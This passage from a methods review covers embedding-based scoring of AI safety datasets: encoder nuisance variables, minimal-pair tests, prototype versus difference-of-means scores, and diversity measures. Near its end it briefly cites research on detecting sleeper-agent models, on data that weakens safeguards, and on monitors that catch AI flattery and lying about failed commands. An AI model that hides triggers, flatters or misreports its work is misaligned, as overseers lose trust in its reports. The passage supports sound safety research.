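The encoders did fairly well when a dangerous word had a harmless meaning. The average normalized cosine was 0.36 for pairs involving figurative language and 0.42 for homonyms. They did worse when context determined whether a prompt was harmful. Asking how to steal a car in the video game *GTA 4* is harmless, but most encoders placed it close to the same question without the game. Pairs of this kind averaged 0.59, and pairs about history averaged 0.64. In one history pair, the harmless question was why Hitler attacked Poland, and the harmful one was why he was right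 to do so.

Normalized cosine on the context pairs varied considerably by encoder, from 0.43 with LLM2vec-Mistral, which is adapted from a language model, to 0.65 with SBERT-all. Training on contradictions did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 make small edits to turn 939 unsafe prompts into safe ones, and measured how similar each unsafe prompt was to the closest of its five safe versions. The similarity averaged 0.73 with SimCSE, another sentence encoder, when it was trained on contradictory sentence pairs and 0.68 when it was not.

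Kim and colleagues treat lower similarity as better, which is reasonable only if the encoder isn't equally sensitive to irrelevant changes. An encoder that placed every reworded prompt far from the original would also score well on their test. Their normalization doesn't rule this out, because it uses random pairs, which measure the distance between unrelated prompts rather than between paraphrases.

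*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a classifier with only 86 million parameters on safety labels. The classifier reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 85.56 out of 100 on XSTest. This is evidence that a small model can learn to distinguish intent when trained to do so, but it does not show that cosine distances from a general-purpose encoder make the same distinction.

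### Language

In multilingual safety datasets, language is another nuisance variable. If an encoder groups texts by language, ten translations of one harmful prompt can look like ten different prompts. An English request for a weapon might also be closer to a harmless English question than to its translation.

The available tests use general text. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) scores encoders from 0 to 1 by comparing distances between languages with distances within each language. It treats 0.60 or more as strong alignment and less than 0.50 as failure. Only encoders trained on translation pairs or for semantic similarity reached 0.60. Some others could perform well on ordinary tasks despite poor alignment. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found language bias in existing encoders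 and reduced it with training that explicitly aligned languages.

A high leaderboard rank is weak evidence that an encoder suits a multilingual safety dataset. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) found that rankings depend on which benchmark datasets and evaluation methods researchers choose. It is more useful to embed a sample of prompts with their translations and check that each prompt is closer to its translation than to other prompts in its own language.

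### Length

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) has the best recent measurements of how text length affects embedding similarity. It took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The average similarity between comments changed with the cutoff, even though the set of comments was the same.

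With DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model not trained to compare sentences, average cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE-base-en-v1.5, which was trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612 over the same lengths. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend. Text length can therefore still affect sentence encoders, though some are much less sensitive to it than others.

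Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the underlying cause is mixed content rather than length. Many encoders build a text's embedding by averaging over its parts, which pulls varied texts towards a common centre. If a text contains k sentences with unit-length embeddings, and its embedding is their normalized average, then the average cosine between the text and its sentences is

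√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

where D is the mean pairwise cosine distance among the sentences. Ten identical sentences give a value of 1. Ten sentences with mutually perpendicular embeddings have D = 1, which gives √0.1, or about 0.32. In this idealized case, a harmful request among nine unrelated sentences would look quite unlike the prompt that contains it.

Real encoders process the whole text together, so the formula is only an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested it with bge-large on groups of ten sentences from research papers. The more varied the sentences were, the further the embedding of the combined text was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is compatible with Liu and Shu's result, because a longer extract from a comment usually contains more varied content as well as more words. Whichever explanation is right, comparing short prompts with long ones is risky.

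*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts with one encoder and found no coordinate that correlated with length strongly enough to change cosine similarity materially. However, many weak correlations can add up, so measuring the cosine itself at different lengths is more convincing than checking coordinates one at a time.

On safety data, length matters partly because safe and unsafe answers can differ in length. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) ranked answers by length alone and obtained an AUC of 0.529 on BeaverTails, 0.595 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.554 on Aegis 2.0, three collections of model answers with safety labels. Twelve surface features, including length and punctuation, reached 0.640 on PKU-SafeRLHF. An embedding score with a similar AUC might reflect little more than how the answers are written. Kadadekar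 did not isolate the effect of length on the embeddings, so the direct evidence for that effect comes from general text.

The simplest remedy is to compare texts of similar length. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five length groups, computed similarity within each group, and averaged the results. A safety researcher can do the same for two datasets, as long as both have enough texts in each group.

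### Truncation and position

An encoder can process only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that the software silently discards anything beyond the limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the embedding reflects only the first few hundred words. If a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) begins with a long story and ends with the harmful request, the request may not affect the embedding.

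Encoders' token limits are often short enough to truncate model answers. Kadadekar's encoders had limits of 256, 384 and 512 tokens, and the study did not check whether safe and unsafe answers were truncated at different rates. A difference could change a comparison between the two groups. The effect of truncation on safety scores remains largely unmeasured.

Text near the end of an input can have less influence on the embedding even when the whole input fits within the encoder's limit. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared passages of at most a few hundred words with their beginnings, middles and ends. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the full passage had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with its beginning, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end. Most of the encoders tested showed the same pattern, though some of the gap may arise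 because the opening of a passage often introduces its subject.

The usual way to avoid truncation is to split long texts into chunks. *TBDFiltering* (2026) split documents that exceeded its encoder's 2,048-token limit, scored each chunk separately and averaged the scores. Fewer than 5% of its documents were that long. The emb-diversity software can also split texts and combine the chunk embeddings.

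Averaging works less well when a single passage matters. Suppose nine chunks of a prompt score 0.1 for harm relevance and one scores 0.9. The average is 0.18, but the maximum is 0.9. The maximum is better for finding a hidden request, though longer texts have more chances to produce a high score by accident. Either way, researchers should count how many texts in each group exceed the limit before comparing the groups.

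### Using several encoders

When the target is broad, there may be no good reason to prefer one encoder. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, faced this problem when they studied whether AI assistance makes people's writing more alike. In one experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote product pitches. Some participants had an AI assistant, and some could earn rewards for originality while others could earn them for technical quality.

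Jo and Raghavan think no single score captures diversity, and they note that researchers can choose from an enormous number of encoders. They therefore fixed a suite of measures before seeing the results, which prevented them from choosing whichever encoder produced the most attractive results. The suite contained seven encoders, including general-purpose and style encoders, and four measures based on words or text compression.

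The results varied enough for the choice of encoder to matter. AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unassisted ones in 19 of 28 embedding tests, which covered seven encoders, two experiments and two kinds of reward. Among people who used AI to write product pitches, rewarding originality significantly increased diversity when measured with six of the seven encoders. In the smaller story experiment, most estimates also showed an increase, but none was significant.

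The nineteen significant tests are not independent, because the encoders all scored the same texts and probably share some biases, so Jo and Raghavan look at the overall pattern instead of relying on any one test. A suite of encoders is also less useful when the target is specific. If the question is whether prompts differ in intent, encoders that ignore intent only add noise. A researcher can avoid this by testing candidate encoders on separate examples and fixing the suite before scoring the real data.

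### A minimal-pair test

A good selection procedure starts by naming the difference between texts that the encoder must capture. For example, a researcher building a dataset about break-ins may need to distinguish unlawful entry from lawful entry. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one chosen respect, in this case whether the entry is lawful. Topic, wording, formality and length are then nuisance variables. Li and colleagues recommend listing the nuisance variables before choosing a measure, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later.

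The researcher next writes 50 to 100 pairs that differ in intent and another 50 to 100 that contain only nuisance differences. "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I pick my own lock?" form an intent pair. Replacing "do" with "can" in the first question gives a nuisance pair. The questions in each pair share six of their eight distinct words, so word overlap can't explain a difference between the two pairs' embedding distances.

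The two sets should have a similar spread of word overlap, or the test will repeat the error that Frias identified. Some intent pairs should therefore differ in most of their words as well as in intent, to match thorough paraphrases in the nuisance set. If the dataset is multilingual, both sets should include pairs of texts in different languages.

The researcher then computes the distance within each pair and the AUC, here the share of comparisons in which an intent pair is further apart than a nuisance pair. The following numbers are invented and assume 60 pairs of each kind, which gives 3,600 comparisons.

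| Encoder | Mean distance, intent pairs | Mean distance, nuisance pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Encoder B gives the largest distance for a change of intent, but it reacts almost as strongly to irrelevant changes. Encoder A reacts more strongly to irrelevant changes than to a change of intent. Encoder C is clearly the best of the three, so it is worth testing at least three encoders before choosing one.

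The number of pairs also matters. If the pairs are independent, encoder C's 95% margin of error is about ±0.07, but it would be about ±0.17 with only ten pairs of each kind. Encoder B's margin is about ±0.10 even with 60 pairs, so its result is compatible with chance.

An overall AUC can hide an encoder's weakness on one type of nuisance pair. Suppose encoder C's nuisance pairs consist of 20 rewordings, 20 changes of formality and 20 prompts with harmless background added. The mean distances are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.19, respectively, and the AUCs against the intent pairs are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60. Encoder C separates intent from wording and formality very well but barely separates it from added length. The researcher could still use it to compare prompts of similar length.

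Someone else should write new pairs for a final check on the chosen encoder. Frias tried to repair the production system by combining cosine similarity with word overlap. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on changed and unchanged instructions) was 0.75 on the project's own set of rewritten instructions but only 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session.

If none of the encoders passes, their distances may still be useful for judging whether prompts cover varied topics. To separate lawful from unlawful requests, the researcher would need human labels or a classifier trained for that purpose.

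## Scoring relevance to a harm or a safe class

Researchers use relevance scores to judge whether a text is about a subject, such as break-ins, and whether it is safe. A set of example prompts about break-ins is often enough to find others on that subject. Finding safe answers takes more than a set of safe examples, at least with the simplest score, because those examples do not determine which direction in the embedding space is safer.

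### Four relevance scores

In the formulas below, x is the embedding of the text to score, scaled to length 1, and m is the average embedding of the reference examples. The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the text and the prototype:

prototype similarity = (x · m) / ‖m‖

Scoring texts against a prototype, the average of the example embeddings, takes one comparison per text, however many examples there are. But an average of varied examples may resemble none of them. For example, if a phishing email and a fake invoice, both examples of fraud, have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), their prototype is (0.5, 0.5). An exact copy of the phishing email then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the prototype, while a text at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two examples, has a similarity of 1.

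The distance to the nearest reference example avoids this problem:

nearest-example distance = smallest value of 1 − x · r over all reference embeddings r

The copied email now has a distance of 0 and the halfway text 0.29. However, one mislabeled or vague example can make many irrelevant texts score as relevant, especially if it is a hub. Averaging the distances to the five or ten nearest examples makes the score less dependent on any one of them.

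An axis projection requires examples of two classes. If s is the mean of the safe examples and u is the mean of the unsafe ones, its simplest form is

axis projection = x · (s − u)

This ranks texts in the same order as the rescaled version given earlier. Researchers often call this score the difference of means.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text is from the reference mean, relative to how much the reference examples vary:

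Mahalanobis distance = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula is equivalent to dividing each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation and then computing the ordinary distance. With standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05, a text 0.2 away from the mean in only the first coordinate has a distance of 1, while a text 0.2 away in only the second has a distance of 4. Estimating Σ takes many reference examples, since for a 384-dimensional encoder it contains 73,920 separate variances and covariances.

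Correcting for spread cannot restore information that the embedding has lost. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy example in which normal and abnormal texts have the same average token embedding, so no distance computed from that average can distinguish them.

A researcher can also compute Mahalanobis distances to several classes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the distance from a prompt's embedding x to a safe mean s and to an unsafe mean u, using the same covariance matrix Σ for both, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. This detects novelty but does not indicate which class the prompt belongs to. To score that, a researcher can subtract the squared distance to the safe mean from the squared distance to the unsafe mean. The terms quadratic in x cancel, which leaves 2x · Σ⁻¹(s − u) plus a constant, so the score is a projection onto the axis between the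 two means, corrected for spread.

### Why safe examples alone do not give a direction

Kadadekar proves that similarity to a safe prototype can rank unsafe answers above safe ones, and that no quantity of safe examples can rule this out. The proof starts from the average scores of the two groups. A group's average cosine similarity to the prototype is the dot product of the group's mean with the prototype's direction, s/‖s‖. The average score of safe answers minus the average score of unsafe answers is therefore

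gap = (‖s‖² − s · u) / ‖s‖

Unsafe answers can score higher on average than safe ones, even against the safe prototype. Suppose the safe mean is (0.6, 0) and the unsafe mean is (0.7, 0.2). The prototype points along (1, 0), so safe answers score 0.6 on average and unsafe answers score 0.7. This could happen if the first coordinate mostly reflected the topic of the prompt, and unsafe answers kept to the topic while safe ones digressed into warnings and alternatives.

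The difference of means gives the correct order. Its direction is (0.6, 0) − (0.7, 0.2), or (−0.1, −0.2). The safe mean scores −0.06 and the unsafe mean scores −0.11, a gap of 0.05. This gap always equals the squared distance between the two means, so it can never be negative.

To show that more safe examples would not help, Kadadekar constructs two sets of unsafe answers compatible with the same safe ones. In this example, suppose every unsafe answer lies at either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). If 65% of them lie at (1, 0), the unsafe mean is (0.3, 0), and the prototype ranks the groups correctly, with a gap of 0.3. If 90% lie at (1, 0), the unsafe mean is (0.8, 0), and the gap is −0.2, so the ranking is reversed. The safe answers are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which case is real.

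Centring on general text does not solve the problem either. If an analyst uses s − c as the scoring direction, where s is the safe mean and c is some other vector, the gap becomes (s − c) · (s − u). Setting c to the average of ordinary web text removes the component that all embeddings share, but the remaining direction runs from ordinary text towards safe answers, and much of that difference may be topic. In the example, c = (0.5, 0) gives a gap of −0.01, so the unsafe group still has the higher average score. Setting c to the unsafe mean u instead gives the difference of means, which gives the safe group the higher average score wherever the groups lie.

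The guarantee applies only to averages. A positive gap does not ensure that most safe answers outrank most unsafe ones, so how well either score works has to be tested on real answers.

### How the scores perform on labeled answers

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) already uses the safe prototype in a system for detecting models with hidden triggers. However, the system was tested on only 40 answers to five prompts, and the triggered answers were far off topic. Kadadekar's test is harder because the safe and unsafe answers mostly respond to the same prompts.

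The test used three corpora. Kadadekar kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which people had labeled one answer safe and the other unsafe. The third, Aegis 2.0, was an auxiliary check because a jury of language models had labeled it and its prompts were not matched. All answers to a given prompt went into the same split, with about 70% of prompts for fitting, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for testing. The test sets contained 1,868 answers from BeaverTails, 3,486 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 948 from Aegis.

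The four encoders were two sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, and two language models, Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. For the language models, Kadadekar averaged the final-layer activations over each answer. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer outranks a randomly chosen unsafe one. The ranges below cover all four encoders.

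| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Answer length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Supervised linear classifier | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labeled corpora, the prototype scored between 0.457 and 0.545, which is close to chance. On Aegis, it scored clearly below chance. After correction for multiple tests, its score differed significantly from chance in seven of the twelve combinations of corpus and encoder, and six of those were below chance. The difference of means scored above chance in all twelve, ranging from 0.588 to 0.738 on the human-labeled corpora and from 0.754 to 0.793 on Aegis.

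The prototype also compared poorly with the surface baselines. Its AUC never exceeded that of answer length by more than 0.016, and it was lower than that of the style features in every combination. Those features included punctuation, capital letters, list formatting and stock refusals, none of which requires an encoder. Refusals do not explain the main result, since at most 5.1% of safe answers opened with one, and removing all such answers changed no AUC for the prototype or the difference of means by more than 0.015.

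The supervised classifier, a logistic regression on the same embeddings, did best. The embeddings therefore contain information about safety, including some that the difference of means does not use. Kadadekar did not tune the classifier, so a better linear score may exist.

A score can have an AUC above chance and still be too weak to filter answers. Kadadekar set each threshold so that about 5% of unsafe answers would pass as safe, then counted how many safe answers passed. A random score would also pass about 5% of the safe answers.

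| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers accepted, safe prototype | 3.7–8.2% | 3.9–6.1% | 0.4–4.5% |
| Safe answers accepted, difference of means | 6.7–9.5% | 15.3–26.3% | 18.9–29.1% |

Even in the best case, the difference of means rejected about 71% of safe answers, and on BeaverTails its advantage over the prototype was small and uncertain. The difference of means might still help decide which answers a person should read first.

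The right sign for the prototype's score depends on the corpus, and an analyst can learn it only from labeled unsafe answers. On Aegis, where the prototype's AUC is far below 0.5, reversing the sign would raise it from 0.358 to 0.642, but an analyst with the labels to justify that could also compute a difference of means. Kadadekar also fitted scores on one corpus and tested them on another. The prototype's AUC ranged from 0.253 to 0.544, while the difference of means stayed above chance in all 24 transfers, at 0.532 to 0.698.

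### How the prompts can inflate a test

Matching prompts, as Kadadekar does, matters because a score can appear to detect unsafe answers when it only reflects their topic. Suppose half of a dataset's prompts concern explosives and get unsafe answers 90% of the time, while the other half concern cooking and get them 10% of the time. A score that gives every cooking answer 1 and every explosives answer 0 has an AUC of 0.90, although it cannot separate safe from unsafe answers on the same topic, such as a refusal from bomb-making instructions.

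Keeping each prompt in a single split does not prevent this. It stops a model from memorizing particular prompts, but the test set still contains other prompts about explosives, which also draw mostly unsafe answers.

Kadadekar measured the effect by embedding only the prompts and using them to predict whether the answers were safe. Each prompt's score was its similarity to a safe prototype minus its similarity to an unsafe one. On the full corpora, the AUC was 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF. On the matched test sets, it fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both answers in a pair have the same prompt.

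On the unmatched Aegis data, the prompts alone still gave 0.621 to 0.649, so they may account for some of the success of the difference of means there. Its more modest results on the other corpora are therefore a better guide to how well it scores answers. When matching isn't possible, a prompt-only score at least shows how much of a result the prompts could explain.

Length can inflate a test result in a similar way. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested spam detection with an anomaly score adapted from a hallucination detector. The score's AUC fell from 0.919 on the original messages to 0.530 after spam and ordinary messages were matched for length. Only about 30% of the messages remained after matching, so the lower figure applies only to the lengths that the two groups share.

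### Using unlabeled answers as the reference

Unsafe examples can be scarce or unpleasant to collect, so it would be useful to replace them with an unlabeled pool that contains both kinds of answer. In theory this works. If a fraction q of the pool is unsafe, and its safe and unsafe answers resemble those in the training data, the pool's mean p satisfies

s − p = q(s − u)

The vector from the pool mean to the safe mean therefore points in the same direction as the difference of means but is shorter. With the example's means and a pool that is half unsafe, p is (0.65, 0.1) and s − p is (−0.05, −0.1), which is half the length of the full difference.

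Sampling error more easily overwhelms a shorter direction. If only 5% of the pool is unsafe, s − p shrinks to (−0.005, −0.01). An error of 0.01 in each coordinate would turn it into (0.005, 0), which ranks the groups in the wrong order. The same error would barely matter with the half-unsafe pool.

Kadadekar tested this with pools of answers to prompts in neither the training nor the test data. The last row below replaces the pool with a small set of labeled unsafe answers, as many as the 5% pool contained.

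| Reference | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unlabeled pool | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Pool with 5% unsafe answers | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| Small labeled unsafe set | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

The full pools were 57%, 51% and 29% unsafe, far more than one would expect in ordinary chatbot traffic. When only 5% of the answers were unsafe, most of the benefit disappeared. The mean of the safe answers in the training data differed from the mean of the safe answers in the pool by 0.64 to 1.40 times the distance between the safe and unsafe means. Unsafe answers that make up 5% of a pool shift the pool's mean by only 0.05 times that distance, so the larger difference easily hid their effect.

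The labeled sets contained 105 unsafe answers for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis. Labeling about a hundred unsafe answers therefore seems a better use of time than collecting a large pool in which they are rare.

### Other methods that learn only from safe text

Kadadekar's result applies to cosine similarity to a single mean. Other one-class methods, which learn from examples of one class only, also model how those examples are spread out. Much better results have been reported for some of them.

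In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts. For each new text, it uses three encoders to measure how the text's neighbourhood overlaps with the neighbourhoods of safe examples, then estimates how unusual those measurements are. The better of its two versions had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99 on six collections of toxic and hateful text. Accounting for the spread of the safe examples can help a great deal. In a simpler comparison by the same researchers, Mahalanobis distance, which does this, separated safe from toxic text with an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance from the mean.

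However, the safe texts in these tests came from datasets of instructions to chatbots, and the harmful ones came from separate collections that included tweets and online comments, so a detector could do well by recognizing the source rather than the harm. On BeaverTails, the two versions had AUCs of only 0.61 and 0.73. Seven of the nine older one-class methods in the same comparison had AUCs between 0.22 and 0.36 on that dataset, which means they usually rated harmful texts as more typical of the safe class than the safe texts were.

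On HH-RLHF, Ganguly and colleagues labeled the answer people preferred as safe and the rejected answer to the same prompt as harmful, and no method did much better than chance. They blame toxic material among the preferred answers. Another likely reason is that people can reject an answer for being unhelpful, so the labels may not separate safe from harmful text.

Saghir shows how Mahalanobis distance can place toxic texts closer, on average, to the safe reference mean than safe texts are. A group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance between the group's centre and the reference mean, plus the group's mean squared distance from its own centre. Suppose safe texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along a single dimension, so their mean squared distance is 1. If toxic texts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, theirs is only 0.25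 + 0.25, or 0.5, even though their centre is further from the reference mean.

Saghir found this pattern in nine features that describe how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. Using distance from non-toxic examples to detect toxic text gave an AUC of 0.457 on one held-out dataset and 0.444 on another. Values below 0.5 mean that toxic texts tended to be closer to those examples than non-toxic texts were. A linear classifier trained on the same features, with labels for both classes, reached 0.656 and 0.644. Artificially widening the toxic group's spread to match the non-toxic group's raised the distance-based AUC on the second dataset from 0.444 to 0.545, which supports the explanation. But the same adjustment made spam detection worse, so it is not a general fix.

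The reversal does not always occur. The 0.457 result was consistent with chance, and in ten further comparisons Saghir found five results significantly above chance, five inconclusive and none significantly reversed. One-class scores can work, but a researcher needs labeled examples of both classes to check whether they work on a given dataset.

Embedding distances may be more useful as an addition to a classifier than as a replacement for one. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, and tested it on seven kinds of failure absent from its training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the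 failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations raised this to 44.8%.

The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had translated into Swahili, because Mahalanobis distance responded to the unfamiliar language rather than to harm. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data used to fit the distance reduced the false-positive rate to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate.

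Ganguly and colleagues also report that their detector, fitted to English text, had an AUC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages. But their safe test examples came from the same general collection as the training data, so the result does not show that the detector would accept harmless text in the other 13 languages.

### Judging whether a dataset is on topic

The formula for the prototype's gap also suggests why topic is easier to score than safety. If the safe mean is again (0.6, 0) and texts on unrelated subjects have a mean of (0.1, 0), the gap between safe answers and unrelated texts is 0.5, while the gap between safe and unsafe answers on the same subject is −0.1. The gap is larger for unrelated texts because they differ from the prototype in subject, which is what its examples have most in common.

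Saghir compared the detection of toxicity and topic fairly directly, scoring texts by their average cosine distance to the ten nearest reference examples, with embeddings from the same small language model and text lengths matched. The AUC was 0.336 for detecting toxic chatbot conversations with non-toxic ones as the reference, and 0.924 for detecting sports news with world news as the reference. Ganguly and colleagues similarly report that nearly all methods did extremely well at separating mathematics problems from texts on subjects such as philosophy and cooking.

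Similar topics can still be hard to separate. In another of Saghir's tests, the same kind of score had an AUC of only 0.573 when both groups were questions from bank customers and differed only in what the customers wanted. A score that reliably separates fraud prompts from cooking prompts may therefore be poor at separating credit-card fraud from identity theft.

High similarity to a set of break-in prompts is reasonable evidence that a dataset is about break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that the prompts are harmful, since questions from locksmiths, crime novelists and people who have lost their keys may score just as high. A better reference for harm would include harmless prompts on the same subject, so that the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts depends less on topic. A researcher could use prototype similarity to discard clearly unrelated prompts, then use the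 difference of means or a classifier to sort the rest for human review.

Scoring data by its similarity to harmful examples still requires safe examples for contrast. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless-looking training data that would weaken a model's safeguards. Ranking the data by similarity to harmful examples alone gave a misleading order, and including safe examples in the comparison largely corrected it. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) likewise compares each candidate with both safe and unsafe averages before filtering it.

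The texts nearest to a harmful reference can also share its format instead of its subject. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* discusses an earlier method that ranked the texts in Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, by average cosine similarity to 100 harmful examples. The top 100 were mainly lists. Training on them weakened a model's safeguards, so the score was useful for predicting that effect, but it would have been poor at finding texts about harmful subjects. Reading the highest-scoring texts would quickly reveal this problem, and adding harmless lists to the contrast set should then reduce the effect of format on the score.

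## Scoring the diversity of a dataset

A dataset can score well for relevance even if it contains only one prompt reworded a thousand times. Researchers usually measure diversity with remote-clique, the mean distance over all pairs, but it can rate two prompts copied many times above a hundred different ones. Other measures avoid this problem but have other flaws, so the right choice depends on what a researcher wants to claim about the dataset.

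### Remote-clique, from a sum to a mean

The name comes from a selection problem. Cevallos, Eisenbrand and Morell (2018), in *Diversity maximization in doubling metrics*, studied how to choose k items from a larger collection so that the chosen items are as far apart as possible. They defined remote-clique as a sum over all pairs of chosen items:

remote-clique (sum) = Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

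Since k is fixed, dividing by the number of pairs would not change which selection scores highest, but dividing does matter when comparing datasets of different sizes. A set of 100 items has 4,950 pairs and a set of 200 has 19,900, so the sum roughly quadruples even if the typical distance stays the same.

Cox, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Directed Diversity*, used a mean instead. They were choosing prompts to help crowd workers write varied messages encouraging exercise, and they measured how varied the prompts and messages were. Their formula is

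remote-clique (mean) = (1/N²) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all i and j

This counts every pair twice and includes each item's zero distance to itself. Leaving out the self-pairs multiplies the score by N/(N − 1), which adds 11% for ten prompts and almost nothing for ten thousand. Riaz and colleagues include the self-pairs, while Su and colleagues leave them out. Algorithm researchers also still use the sum, for example in *Fully dynamic clustering and diversity maximization in doubling metrics* (2023). A paper that reports remote-clique should therefore give the formula it used.

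Cox and colleagues already warned that their version is "insensitive to highly clustered points". With cosine distance, a few lines of algebra show why.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose every embedding has length 1, and let m be their mean. As with random pairs of texts, the average dot product equals the squared length of the mean vector, and including self-pairs makes this exact:

(1/N²) Σ xᵢ · xⱼ = ((1/N) Σ xᵢ) · ((1/N) Σ xⱼ) = m · m = ‖m‖²

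For unit vectors the dot product is the cosine, so

remote-clique = 1 − ‖m‖²

The score depends only on the length of the mean vector, so two datasets with equally long mean vectors get the same score, however differently their prompts are arranged in embedding space.

Remote-clique can score a dataset of two repeated prompts as more diverse than a dataset of 100 distinct prompts. Two invented datasets of 100 prompts each illustrate this. Dataset A contains two unrelated prompts, with a cosine of 0, each appearing 50 times. The average cosine over its 10,000 ordered pairs is 0.5, so its remote-clique is 0.5. Dataset B contains 100 distinct prompts, and every pair has a cosine of 0.6. Its average cosine, which also counts each prompt paired with itself, is (100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.6)/10,000, or 0.604, so its remote-clique is 0.396.

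The same limit applies to published averages. Distances in SafeGenExplicit56k, the collection of image prompts, are centred near 0.6, so its mean vector must have a length of about 0.63. The average distance does not show whether the prompts form one loose cloud or several tight clusters.

Cevallos and colleagues note that the cosine distance between unit vectors is half their squared straight-line distance. Remote-clique with cosine distance is therefore the variance of the embeddings, their mean squared distance from m. It is fast to compute because finding the mean takes one pass through the embeddings, with no need to compare every pair.

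The identity is exact only for cosine distance. Cox and colleagues used the angle itself, and other researchers use straight-line distance, but changing the distance does not fix the problem. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1 and averaged the straight-line distances between them. Putting four points at each corner gave 0.91, the highest score possible. Spreading the points across the square gave only 0.71, although that arrangement looks much more diverse.

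Remote-clique also becomes less informative as diversity grows. If a dataset consists of g equal-sized groups of identical items, with no similarity between groups, the score is 1 − 1/g. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) cites this flattening as one reason to use a different measure.

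### Four alternatives

Chamfer distance is the mean distance from each item to its nearest neighbour:

Chamfer distance = (1/N) Σᵢ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ), taking the minimum over all j ≠ i

Repetition directly lowers the score. If every prompt has an exact copy, the score is 0, even if the dataset contains fifty unrelated prompts, each appearing twice.

Minimum-spanning-tree dispersion starts by linking all the items into one network. Of all the ways to connect N items with N − 1 links, the minimum spanning tree has the smallest total length. The measure is that total:

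MST dispersion = Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), over the links in the tree

Duplicates add nothing, because a link between two copies has length 0. Cox and colleagues preferred this measure for selecting prompts because it works well on clustered data. Like remote-clique, it can be computed as a sum or a mean.

The Vendi Score uses similarities instead of distances. The analyst puts the cosine of every pair into an N × N table, divides the table by N and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N. Each eigenvalue is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so the eigenvalues add up to 1. Then

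Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

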